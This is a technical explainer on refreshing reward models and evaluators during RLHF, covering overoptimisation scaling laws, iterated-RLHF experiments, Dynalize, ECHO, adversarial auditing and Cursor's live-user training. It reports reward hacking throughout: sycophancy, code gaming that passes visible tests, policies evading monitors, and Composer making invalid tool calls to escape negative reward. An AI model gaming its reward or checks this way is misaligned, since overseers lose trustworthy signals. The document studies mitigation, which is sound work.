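Meta followed a similar schedule for Llama 2-Chat, released in 2023. It collected comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The batches grew from about 5,600 comparisons to 249,000 and totaled 1.4 million. Over the same period, Meta trained five successive RLHF versions of the model, about one for every three batches. Before each new version, the team gathered preferences on the latest model's outputs.

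Meta also found that using only the newest data can cause forgetting. The third version learned only from the second version's best responses and was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. The team then included the best responses from all earlier versions, which fixed the problem.

### How far a policy can move before a refresh

Gao and colleagues used a simulation to measure how far a policy can safely move between refreshes, which a weekly schedule does not show. Because human labels are expensive, they used a fixed 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices. They then optimised policies against each proxy and tracked the gold score, setting the initial policy's score to zero.

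For reinforcement learning, the gold score fitted the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{init}})}.$$

The square root makes $d$ behave like a distance, because for small changes KL divergence grows with the square of the change. In these runs KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to that number. The coefficient $\alpha$ is the gain per unit of distance at $d = 1$, and $\beta$ determines how quickly the gain per unit shrinks as $d$ increases. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ and about the same $\alpha$.

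To find the peak, set the derivative to zero:

$$R'(d) = \alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1\right).$$

The second derivative, $-\beta/d$, is negative, so this is a maximum, with height $\beta d^*$. The score returns to zero at $e$ times the peak distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

With invented values of $\alpha = 0.33$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the gold score peaks at $d^* = e^{2.3}$, or about 10, where the KL divergence is about 100 and the score is about 1. Because $d^*$ depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$, a slightly better reward model allows a much longer run. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.09 moves the peak to a distance of 14.4 and roughly doubles its KL divergence.

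Now suppose developers refresh the reward model once and then train until the next peak. Gao and colleagues analyse repeated refreshes under two simplifying assumptions. The coefficients stay the same in every round, and the distances covered in successive rounds add up. With these assumptions, the example gives:

| Distance at refresh | Gold score at refresh | Gold score at next peak | Total distance |
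|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (before the peak) | 0.85 | 1.84 | 15 |
| 10 (at the peak) | 1.00 | 1.99 | 20 |
| 20 (after the peak) | 0.61 | 1.61 | 30 |

Refreshing too early gives up some improvement the old reward model could still have provided. Refreshing too late is worse here, because the policy moves twice as far as in the first case and ends with a lower score. The timing need not be exact, since the curve is flat near its top. Refreshing at a distance of 8 or 12 gives up only about 2% of the first peak's height. The peak is hard to detect in practice because the proxy score keeps rising past it, so developers need fresh human judgments.

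If developers split a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, the final score under the same assumptions is

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

For a total distance of 20, two rounds score 1.39 higher than a single run, and each further doubling of the number of rounds adds another 1.39. Gao and colleagues warn that the formula must fail below some minimum distance per round, and its curve has an unrealistic infinite slope at zero, so it can't be relied on when it implies unlimited improvement from ever more frequent refreshes. The formula also leaves out the cost of labels.

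### How much further more data allows a policy to go

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons led to higher gold scores, but not how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the number of comparisons in any simple way. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply a rule for the best achievable improvement. They model a policy as choosing among responses whose true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the policy may move by at most a KL divergence of $K$, and the reward model learns from $M$ comparisons, the gain over the original policy is at most

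$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The bound combines two limits. A policy that stays close to the original can't select very strongly, which gives the first limit, $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, so the data cannot identify anything better than the best of these. The best of $n$ normally distributed values lies roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the average. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

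Each additional comparison raises the ceiling by less, and the gains shrink quickly. If one ignores $p$ and the constants, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm and raises the ceiling by only 41%. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so this test alone hardly distinguishes the two logarithmic rules.

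Given the revision, developers should expect a refresh that just adds more comparisons of the same kind to let the policy go only slightly further than before. But the theorem assumes that whoever chooses the pairs knows nothing about their quality. Iterated RLHF breaks this assumption on purpose, because the policy that writes the new responses has already learned from earlier choices. Aouad and colleagues leave such adaptive collection to future work.

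Developers also should not use $\log M$ directly as the KL limit for a training run. The experiments sampled many responses from a fixed model and then selected or reweighted them, without training a policy. Choosing the best of 8,192 responses corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 8, and Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL for a similar improvement.

### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

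Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated refreshes in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 million or 160 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters simulated the human labeller and supplied the gold score. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the simulated labeller chose between them. The researchers trained a new reward model on the choices and then optimised the policy for 6,000 steps with a very small KL penalty. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy on 2,000 new instructions. They ran almost every configuration with eight random seeds.

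In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence exceeded about 200, and it fell below zero. When the researchers reset the policy to the fine-tuned model before each round, the collapse had disappeared by the fourth round. The policy also reached a higher gold score at the same KL divergence in later rounds. Better reward models therefore changed the coefficients in Gao and colleagues' formula, which their analysis of repeated refreshes assumes are constant.

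Wolf and colleagues compared three ways to use the accumulated comparisons. Pooling all of them worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Using only the latest 1,000 worked less well, and a fixed-size sample drawn from all the rounds did only slightly better.

Pooling helps partly because it provides more data. The pooled set had grown to 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round, and Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, although the threshold may differ between set-ups. But quantity cannot explain why the collapse disappeared. The reward model that used only the latest data had 1,000 comparisons in the fourth round, as many as in the first, and the policy still didn't collapse. Those comparisons came from a policy that training had already changed, so they covered the kind of response that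 the first reward model had failed on.

If developers reset the policy before each round, it starts by writing the kind of response that the first round covered, so old comparisons remain useful. The reward model has to be accurate throughout the policy's training, not just at the end. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) describes a method that retains early data for a related reason. The early data was expected to prevent forgetting, and newer comparisons were expected to capture improved responses better.

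Gauthier and colleagues warn that retraining a reward model on the outputs of a policy that exploits it can reinforce the errors being exploited. Wolf and colleagues, who pooled the data and reset the policy, instead saw the gap between the proxy and gold scores narrow from round to round, though it never closed completely. When they compared the full distributions of the two scores instead of the averages, the mismatch still grew at high KL divergence in every round.

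Most methods improved more slowly after three rounds. This is unsurprising when each round adds the same number of comparisons to a growing pool. Under the $\sqrt{\log M}$ rule, going from 1,000 to 2,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by 4.9%, and the next two rounds raise it by 2.6% and 1.8%. These figures are only a rough guide, because the rule doesn't strictly apply to data from a changing policy. The small reward models may also have been close to the limit of what they could represent.

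Pooling increases the compute needed for each round of reward-model training, so the researchers also tried combining the reward models themselves. For models with 70 million parameters, averaging the scores or the weights worked no better than using the latest reward model alone. For models with 160 million, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one worked nearly as well as pooling by the fourth round.

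The rounds are not guaranteed to converge. Wolf and colleagues point out that policy optimisation generally violates the convergence condition from performative prediction, because a small change in the reward model can change the policy's outputs a great deal. With their KL penalty of 0.0001, if the scores of two responses differed by just 0.001, a fully optimised policy would change their relative odds by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Training stops well short of that optimum, but tiny revisions to the reward model can still have large effects.

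### Carrying the policy over or resetting it

Developers can also start each round from the policy that the last round produced, to keep the improvements made so far. This approach did worst in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. The carried-over policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not exceed zero in the third or fourth. A policy that started each round from the fine-tuned model, with comparisons sampled in the same way, improved in every round.

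The researchers attribute the failure to a loss of variety. Prolonged optimisation lowers a policy's *entropy*, a measure of how varied its responses are, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the policy produces. If a good style of answer has become so rare that it appears once in 10,000 responses, there is an 82% chance that none of the 2,000 responses collected for a round contains it. In that case, the labeller cannot prefer it, and the new reward model may not learn its value. Even if the reward model scores it correctly, the policy will seldom produce such an answer and receive the reward.

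A KL penalty measured from the previous round's policy can worsen the problem, although the effect was probably small here because the penalty was so weak. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes a similar problem in iterated *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Each round usually uses the previous round's policy as its reference, so bias from noisy preferences enters the next objective and may grow.

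Resetting avoids both problems because the fine-tuned model still gives varied responses and has not learned to exploit any reward model. The comparisons and the new reward model preserve what the researchers learned in earlier rounds. But each policy has to relearn everything in a single run, which limits how far it can improve.

This also affects the worked example. Under the formula, the score rises from 0.61 to 1.61 after a late refresh, which assumes that a damaged policy can learn as easily as an undamaged one. Wolf and colleagues' carried-over policy did not recover like this. Resetting the policy removes the damage but also the first round's gain, so the final score depends on a single run against the latest reward model.

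A compromise is to start each round with weights interpolated between the last round's initial and final policies. On average, this method's results improved steadily over the four rounds, more so with the larger reward model, but it did not fix the most badly overoptimised runs. It also didn't overtake resetting, although Wolf and colleagues think it might with more rounds.

These results are a reason not to carry over an overoptimised policy, but they are weaker evidence against carrying over one that developers stopped before its peak, because every run lasted the full 6,000 steps. Wolf and colleagues also stress early stopping for any method other than a reset.

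### What a small simulation can show about frontier training

The main advantage of a small simulation is control. Four rounds took about 35 hours per seed on a single processor, plus about 18 hours to score the results, so Wolf and colleagues could change one choice at a time and repeat the whole process. An AI company is unlikely to repeat a months-long project eight times to test whether resetting the policy helps. The researchers could also check the gold score throughout training, which would take a lot of human labour in a real project. The simulation is therefore good evidence that the starting policy *can* determine whether a refresh works.

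The numbers are much less likely to carry over. A response's KL divergence is summed over its tokens, and responses in this study had at most 256 tokens, so a divergence of 200 means an average of at least 0.78 per token. A model that writes 10,000 tokens would reach 200 with an average of only 0.02 per token, which might be a harmless change. The plateau after three rounds also depends on collecting 1,000 comparisons per round.

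Greater scale could reduce overoptimisation or worsen it. Larger reward models are harder to overoptimise, and the ones in this study were tiny, so a frontier developer might see a later peak and a less severe collapse. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, which suggests that larger policies don't necessarily overoptimise sooner. But they tested only two sizes and considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warn that their curves may not hold for models that can.

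The evidence for collecting fresh comparisons includes both simulations and Bai and colleagues' equal-sized datasets, which came from real people and a much larger model. The evidence for resetting the policy is narrower because the direct comparison used one small policy. A frontier developer could test resetting in a single round by training a carried-over policy and a reset one against the same new reward model and asking people to compare their responses.

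The simulated labeller is the hardest limitation to remove. Its judgments are correct by definition, so a reward model that matches them perfectly has no errors. Human raters, however, can prefer a response that only appears good. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball, and note that their experiments leave out this kind of error. If raters consistently miss a flaw, each refresh trains the reward model to miss it too. The gap between the reward model and the raters would shrink from round to round, as it did in the simulation, while the policy kept exploiting the flaw.

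## Updating the evaluator while a training run is in progress

When developers update the reward model only between rounds, a policy can learn to exploit a flaw in most of its responses before the run ends. Some recent methods therefore update the evaluator every few steps, or at every step. This takes extra computation and changes the learner's objective during training. Mistakes in the evaluator also affect training before anyone has checked them.

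### Writing penalties during the run

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) present Dynalize, a method that keeps the reward model fixed and adds a changing list of penalties. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on each of two tasks, writing counselling replies and short stories. At each step, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 prompts.

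Every five steps, a large language model called the proposer read 32 of the latest responses, two from each of 16 prompts, along with their scores. It looked for bad habits in the responses that the reward model preferred. It could add one penalty at a time, and only for a habit it had found under at least two prompts. A smaller model, the judge, checked every response against the whole list. The reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ at step $t$ was

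$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda \sum_{j \in \mathcal{B}_t} h_j(x,y),$$

where $r_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, $\mathcal{B}_t$ is the current list, and $h_j$ is 1 if the judge finds habit $j$ and 0 otherwise. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5, so a reply with a score of 1.2 and two penalised habits received 0.2, less than a clean reply with a score of 0.9.

Baldo and colleagues measured quality with two outside benchmarks. MindEval rates simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing rates stories from 0 to 100. A "late" score is the average over steps 150 to 200.

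| Training | MindEval, best | MindEval, late | EQ-Bench, best | EQ-Bench, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Late in training, the reward model gave higher scores to the policies trained without penalties, which is the usual sign of overoptimisation. Stopping those runs at their best checkpoints would reduce Dynalize's late lead from 0.45 to 0.15 points on MindEval and from 4.8 to 1.9 points on EQ-Bench.

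About half of the late gain on MindEval came from one of the benchmark's five criteria, which covers whether replies sound natural and avoid formulaic phrases. The score on that criterion rose by 1.14 points, while clinical accuracy rose by 0.19. The proposer model also served as the benchmark's judge, which could have favoured Dynalize, but scoring the same conversations with two other judge models gave late gaps of 0.46 and 0.64.

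### How "Okay" spread before its penalty arrived

A counsellor who opens one reply with "Okay" does no harm, but a reward model that scores replies one at a time cannot detect that the policy does it constantly. Without penalties, the share of replies that opened this way grew from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize, the share grew in the same way until a penalty for filler openings was added to the list at step 47, after the policy had generated about 24,000 replies.

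Sampling accounts for part of this lag. If 1% of replies share a habit, and replies are independent, a sample of 32 has about a 4% chance of including it under two or more prompts. The chance is 47% for a habit in 5% of replies and 84% for one in 10%. Even then, the proposer has to identify the habit and classify it as bad. Training also accepts replies up to eight steps old, some of which the judge may have checked before the penalty existed.

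A penalty added late can also be weak. Like GRPO, Dynalize's training algorithm compares each response with the average for the same prompt. If a share $s$ of those responses has the habit, a new penalty of size $\lambda$ lowers each of them by $\lambda(1-s)$ relative to the average and raises each of the others by $\lambda s$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $s = 0.6$, these changes are −0.2 and +0.3. If all 16 responses to a prompt have the habit, the penalty cancels out and has no effect on training. When 99% of a policy's responses have the habit, this happens in about 85% of groups. A penalty for the word "galactic" could easily have had little effect late in the creative-writing run without penalties, because almost every story eventually contained that word.

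Common habits, including filler openings, persisted at low rates until the end of the Dynalize run, while several rarer ones disappeared within a few steps. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't prevent a habit from appearing, because it reacts only to what the policy already does.

Another set of runs tested whether the reward model would give repetitive replies lower scores if it had the earlier replies in its input. The policy wrote up to four replies in the same conversation, and the reward model scored each one with the previous replies included. Without penalties, MindEval scores still rose and then fell.

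### What a changing reward costs

The judge checks 2,560 responses for every 32 that the proposer reads, so most of the extra computation goes to applying the penalties rather than finding them. The proposer runs in the background without delaying training.

A changing reward is also harder to interpret. If 60% of replies break a new penalty, the average reward drops by 0.3 immediately, although the policy is no worse than before. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), which describes a system whose agents and evaluators both evolve, gives a bound for this kind of problem. Let $q_{\text{old}}$ be the current evaluator's score on the objective used to choose it, and $q_{\text{new}}$ its successor's score on the revised objective. Then

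$$q_{\text{new}} \ge q_{\text{old}} - (\delta + 2\eta),$$

where $\eta$ allows for measurement error and $\delta$ is the most that the change of objective can alter any evaluator's score. A new evaluator can therefore score lower than its predecessor even if the selection worked properly. In that system, three quarters of the objective is accuracy on a fixed set of examples, and only the remaining quarter depends on a changing set of adversarial ones. This keeps $\delta$ at or below 0.25.

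Mistaken penalties can be hard to reverse. Dynalize removes a penalty only when no sampled response triggers it, so if the proposer mistakes a good habit for a bad one, the penalty stays until training has nearly eliminated the habit. The correction can also be stronger than intended. Despite a check for duplicates, several of the 20 counselling penalties concerned unrequested explanations, so a response could lose 0.5 for the same explanation under each of these penalties active at the time.

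Updating the evaluator frequently doesn't help if the updates miss the current flaws. *EvoRS* (2026) compares three kinds of evaluator on writing tasks. Reward-hacking patterns increased during training under both a static evaluator and one with dynamic *rubrics* (lists of scoring criteria). They stayed lower under EvoRS, which revises its reward system in response to failures in the policy's own outputs.

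### Retraining the reward model on the discovered habits

Developers might prefer to repair the reward model itself. Dynalize lists the habits that the reward model favours, with many examples of each, and Baldo and colleagues used these to build new training pairs for counselling. Each pair contained two replies to the same prompt. The preferred reply triggered no penalties and scored above the 75th percentile on the original reward model, while the rejected reply triggered at least one penalty. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original ones and trained a new reward model.

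The new reward model's accuracy on the test set was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the original. Training a policy on the new model alone led to hacking again: MindEval scores rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising. Adding Dynalize again gave better results, and the proposer found 15 habits, most of them different from the original 20. One was to close a conversation with a curt "Night." or "Talk soon.", almost the opposite of the padding the original reward model had favoured. A few old habits also came back, such as asking several questions at once.

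The test accuracy did not reveal the problem because it measures agreement on a fixed set of replies, not on the replies a policy learns to produce. The choice of pairs may also have limited the repair. The original reward model helped select the preferred replies, so any flaw the proposer had missed could carry over to the new reward model.

The result is strong evidence against relying on a single fix for known flaws. It is weaker evidence against refreshing the evaluator with human data, because the new labels came from the judge and the old reward model, not from psychologists. Fresh comparisons in every round ended the collapse in Wolf and colleagues' simulation.

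### Training a critic alongside the policy

*No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ECHO, a training method for agents that carry out tasks in many steps. ECHO updates its evaluator as often as it updates the policy, and on the same batch. The evaluator, also called a critic, is a language model that writes advice. Unlike the critic in actor-critic learning, it doesn't estimate future reward.

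The policy first attempts a task, and an external reward model gives the attempt a score $s_o$ between 0 and 1. The critic then writes eight critiques. The policy tries again with each one, and each new attempt receives a score $s_r$. The policy learns from the new scores, and the critic's reward for each critique is

$$\ln\frac{1-s_o+\eta}{1-s_r+\eta}, \qquad \eta = 0.1.$$

The critic's reward is about 0.29 for an improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 but only 0.05 for one from 0.10 to 0.15. The formula therefore encourages the critic to look for the small remaining faults in a nearly correct attempt.

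Li and colleagues compared ECHO with ordinary GRPO and with a version that never updated the critic. The table gives scores for a policy with 4 billion parameters on simulated online shopping (WebShop), household tasks (ALFWorld), science experiments (SciWorld) and questions that require several searches (DeepSearch).

| Method | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld | DeepSearch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
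| GRPO without a critic | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 | 70.6 |
| Frozen critic | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 | 69.5 |
| ECHO | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 | 77.9 |

On average, the frozen critic was slightly worse than no critic. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, it beat plain GRPO on three of the four tasks but fell nine points behind on SciWorld. ECHO was best on every task with both policies, but it increased training time by 11% to 25%, mostly because the second attempts involve longer texts.

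Li and colleagues tested whether the policy's failures changed during training by collecting failed attempts from early, middle and late versions. Another model diagnosed each failure, and the researchers mapped the diagnoses by similarity. The main types of failure shifted substantially in WebShop and DeepSearch, and less completely in ALFWorld and SciWorld. ECHO's critiques also became more specific in WebShop, where general advice fell from 62% of critiques to 9% and critiques that identified a precise error rose from 13% to 42%. Late in training, a second WebShop attempt gained 7.5 points with a critique and 0.2 without one.

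Staleness probably explains only part of the frozen critic's poor results. Freezing the critic hurt the smaller policy most on SciWorld, where the types of failure overlapped more than in WebShop. The frozen critic also seems not to have been trained as a critic, so it may have given poor advice from the start. Freezing a trained critic halfway through a run would separate the two explanations. The best evidence for staleness is the WebShop run, in which the frozen critic did well early but improved more slowly later.

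### Training a detector against a policy that seeks flaws

Dynalize and ECHO respond to the policy's faults only after they appear. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate policy, the Hacker, to look for flaws in a fixed reward model before the real run begins. The Hacker earns reward for high scores and for escaping detection by the Auditor, a small network that uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability $A$ that a response is genuinely good.

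If the Auditor learns too quickly, the Hacker gets no useful signal about what to try next, and if it learns too slowly, it misses new exploits. Beigi and colleagues therefore begin with a fixed ratio of Auditor to Hacker updates, then update the Auditor only while its average confidence in the Hacker's recent responses is above a threshold, which suggests that the Hacker is evading it. The Hacker trains against a slowly changing average of the Auditor, like a target network. The Auditor also keeps training on old exploits so that it doesn't forget them.

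They tested several update ratios, then trained a policy with each Auditor and measured that policy's behaviour. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means passing visible tests without solving the problem.

| Hacker updates per Auditor update | Sycophancy | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40.6% | 24.1% |
| 5 | 36.4% | 18.4% |
| 7 | 36.1% | 19.2% |
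| 10 | 38.2% | 22.2% |

In the real training run, the policy's reward is the reward model's score multiplied by $A^\gamma$, where $A$ is the Auditor's score. The Auditor's scores averaged 0.89 for 500 good responses and 0.21 for 500 exploitative ones, although the reward model scored both groups about equally. With $\gamma = 2$, responses with those Auditor scores would keep about 79% and 4% of their reward. The formula suits only positive reward model scores, because multiplying a negative score by a fraction raises it.

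With Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary RLHF produced sycophancy in 67.6% of cases and code gaming in 56.9%. The Auditor reduced these rates to 36.4% and 18.4%, while retraining the reward model on the Hacker's responses reduced them only to 43.1% and 32.3%. Beigi and colleagues freeze the Auditor during the real run, so it is no more up to date than the retrained reward model, though they describe retraining as a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around. The Auditor's advantage more likely comes from information in the reward model's activations that is lost in the final score than from the continuous, real-time protection they credit it with.

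Freezing the Auditor keeps the objective from changing during training, but it relies on the Hacker having already found the important exploits. The researchers argue that ordinary training puts less pressure on the Auditor than training a policy to evade it does. They also note that their method may miss failures caused by faults in the preference data.

### Shared errors and the need for outside data

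ECHO's results support updating the evaluator and the policy together, but synchronised updates correct only the errors that come from being out of date. Suppose an evaluator overrates flattery by an amount $b$, and at each update it learns from a mixture of its own verdicts and unbiased outside judgments. If outside judgments make up a share $a$ of the data and the evaluator fits the average, then

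$$b_{n+1} = (1-a)\,b_n.$$

Seven updates remove about half the bias when $a = 0.1$. If $a = 0$, no number of updates changes the bias, because each one fits the evaluator to judgments it already makes.

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* describes an evaluator that writes yes-or-no criteria for the policy's current responses and earns a reward for criteria that separate them. If a share $\bar v$ of the responses meets a criterion, the reward is $\bar v(1-\bar v)$, which is highest when half of them meet it. Swapping every yes and no reverses the ranking of the responses but leaves this reward unchanged, so the evaluator can earn a high reward for criteria that favor worse responses. The method therefore also tests the criteria on a separate set of responses whose correct ranking is known.

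Experiments with a single model that both answers and judges also show the need for outside data. *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained such a model on different mixtures of data. Trained on preference comparisons and reasoning problems, the model scored 85.15 on RewardBench, a test of judging ability. When open-ended instructions, on which it graded its own answers, replaced the preference comparisons, it scored 62.39, only about five points more than before training.

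ECHO's policy and critic learn from the same external reward model, and Li and colleagues warn that both may adopt its errors. The critic would then learn to recommend whatever the reward model overrates, and the policy would learn to follow those recommendations. Wang and colleagues describe the general risk that an evaluator and a policy settle on shared shortcuts, and suggest outside preference data or an adversarial evaluator as safeguards. An adversarial evaluator adds another risk, because a policy trained against a monitor can learn to evade it.

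Joint updating can do harm even when the rewards are accurate. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) trained one small model to write, compare and repair programs, with unit tests providing the rewards. After five rounds, this model's KL divergence from the original was about 34 times that of a model trained only to write programs. It solved 77.1% of the problems in a separate benchmark on the first attempt, compared with 79.6% for both the other trained model and the original. The difference is about four problems out of 164 and comes from a single run, so the extra drift is the more reliable finding.

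Outside reference data limits what a changing evaluator can learn. According to *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, evaluators can drift if this data is weak or biased, while good data keeps them accurate but limits them to the standard it contains. New kinds of response may require new human judgments, which usually take much longer to collect than five training steps take to run.

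## Training on the reactions of live users

A company with a popular product has a cheap source of outside judgments, because users react to its model all day by accepting or rejecting suggestions, pressing thumbs-up, or complaining in their next message. These reactions arrive within seconds or hours, while paid raters usually label responses in rounds. If the company trains the model on user reactions, the overseer consists of the users and the code that turns their reactions into rewards.

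### What a delay costs

Online learning theory measures the cost of late feedback as extra *regret*. A learner's regret after $n$ rounds is the total reward of the best single option in hindsight, minus the total reward the learner collected:

$$R_n = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^n r_t(a) - \sum_{t=1}^n r_t(a_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the option it chose in round $t$. Suppose a code editor can offer suggestions in two styles, and users accept 30% of one and 20% of the other. If the editor shows the worse style 500 times before it settles on the better one, its expected regret is 50 accepted suggestions.

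Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that the effect of a delay depends on how the rewards are generated. In a *stochastic* problem, each option's rewards come from a fixed distribution, as in the example. If every reaction arrives 99 rounds late, the delay adds at most $99 \times 0.1 = 9.9$ to the bound on expected regret, however long the editor runs. A late reaction is as informative as a prompt one, so the delay does harm only because the editor makes some choices before the reaction arrives.

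In an *adversarial* problem, the rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round, so old feedback may say little about the present. If a learner without delay has a regret of at most $f(n)$, Joulani and colleagues' method guarantees at most

$$(\tau+1)\, f\!\left(\frac{n}{\tau+1}\right)$$

with a constant delay of $\tau$ rounds. For 10,000 rounds and the typical $f(n)=\sqrt n$, a delay of 99 raises the bound from 100 to 1,000. The method runs 100 copies of the learner in rotation, so that each copy gets its feedback before its next turn. But each copy learns from only 100 rounds and can have a regret of 10, which adds up to 1,000.

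Later work improved this bound for learners that see only the reward of the option they chose. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) gives the optimal rate for $K$ options and $T$ rounds as $\sqrt{KT}+\sqrt{D}$, up to constants and logarithms, where $D$ is the sum of all the delays. With 100 options and the same delay as before, this is about 2,000, while the older formula gives 10,000. The regret caused by delay still grows with the number of rounds, unlike in the stochastic case. The paper's algorithm comes close to the best possible regret in both cases without requiring advance knowledge of which one applies.

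A product with a large, stable group of users is probably closer to the stochastic case, so a delay of a few hours should add little regret. But regret counts only the reward the learner receives. If the reward is a thumbs-up, a policy that flatters everyone could have almost no regret. The comparison with a fixed option also leaves out any effect the learner has on its users, such as teaching them to expect flattery.

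### Cursor's Tab model

The code editor Cursor has trained two models on users' live reactions. The simpler one, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. The programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. In 2025, Tab handled over 400 million requests a day. Cursor became Grok Build in November 2026, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.

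Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the policy does best to make a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%.

The training method needs on-policy data, so after each update the team has to give users the new version and watch what they do with it. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

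The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the number of opportunities stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), so the benefit was fewer interruptions. For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would now accept 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49.

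### A new Composer checkpoint every five hours

Composer, Cursor's other model, is an agent that edits files and runs commands. Developers usually train such agents in simulated coding environments, but the user is much harder to simulate than the computer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described how they train Composer on real users instead.

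Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint (a saved version of the model). Software in the editor records how users respond, and the team converts these records into rewards, which it uses to update the model's weights. The team then runs a set of tests on the new checkpoint, including the company's own CursorBench, and releases it if there are no significant regressions. A cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day.

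That is longer than Tab's cycle, although the two figures may not cover the same steps. Reactions to Composer also take longer to arrive, usually up to an hour, while a programmer accepts or ignores a Tab suggestion almost immediately. But the lag measured in learner updates stays close to zero, because nearly all the data comes from the checkpoint that the team is about to update. Jackson and colleagues give two reasons for keeping this lag small. User reactions are so noisy that training needs large batches even with on-policy data, and older data would make this harder. It would also make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it still helps. Asynchronous training can collapse when too much delay is combined with too large a step.

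The team compared the trained version of Composer 1.5 with the previous one in an *A/B test*, which gives different versions to different users:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edits remain in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

The company reported these figures itself, without sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures also resemble the reactions that Composer trains on, so they are weak evidence of any wider improvement. For example, an agent could raise the share of its edits that survive by attempting only easy ones.

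Outsiders have tested a later model, Composer 2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that it came third on several independent coding benchmarks, behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but first on CursorBench. These results show that Composer was competitive, but not how much live training contributed, because the company had also trained it on a much larger set of artificial tasks. Nobody outside the company seems to have tested the effect of the five-hour cycle itself.

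### Broken tool calls and unnecessary questions

Composer learned at least two ways to avoid bad rewards. To read a file or run a command, it has to make a *tool call* in a fixed format. The team originally discarded any example with an invalid call, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. If success earns 1 and failure −1, a task with a 30% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.4, which is worse than having the attempt discarded. Jackson and colleagues corrected this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. They do not say how they noticed the problem.

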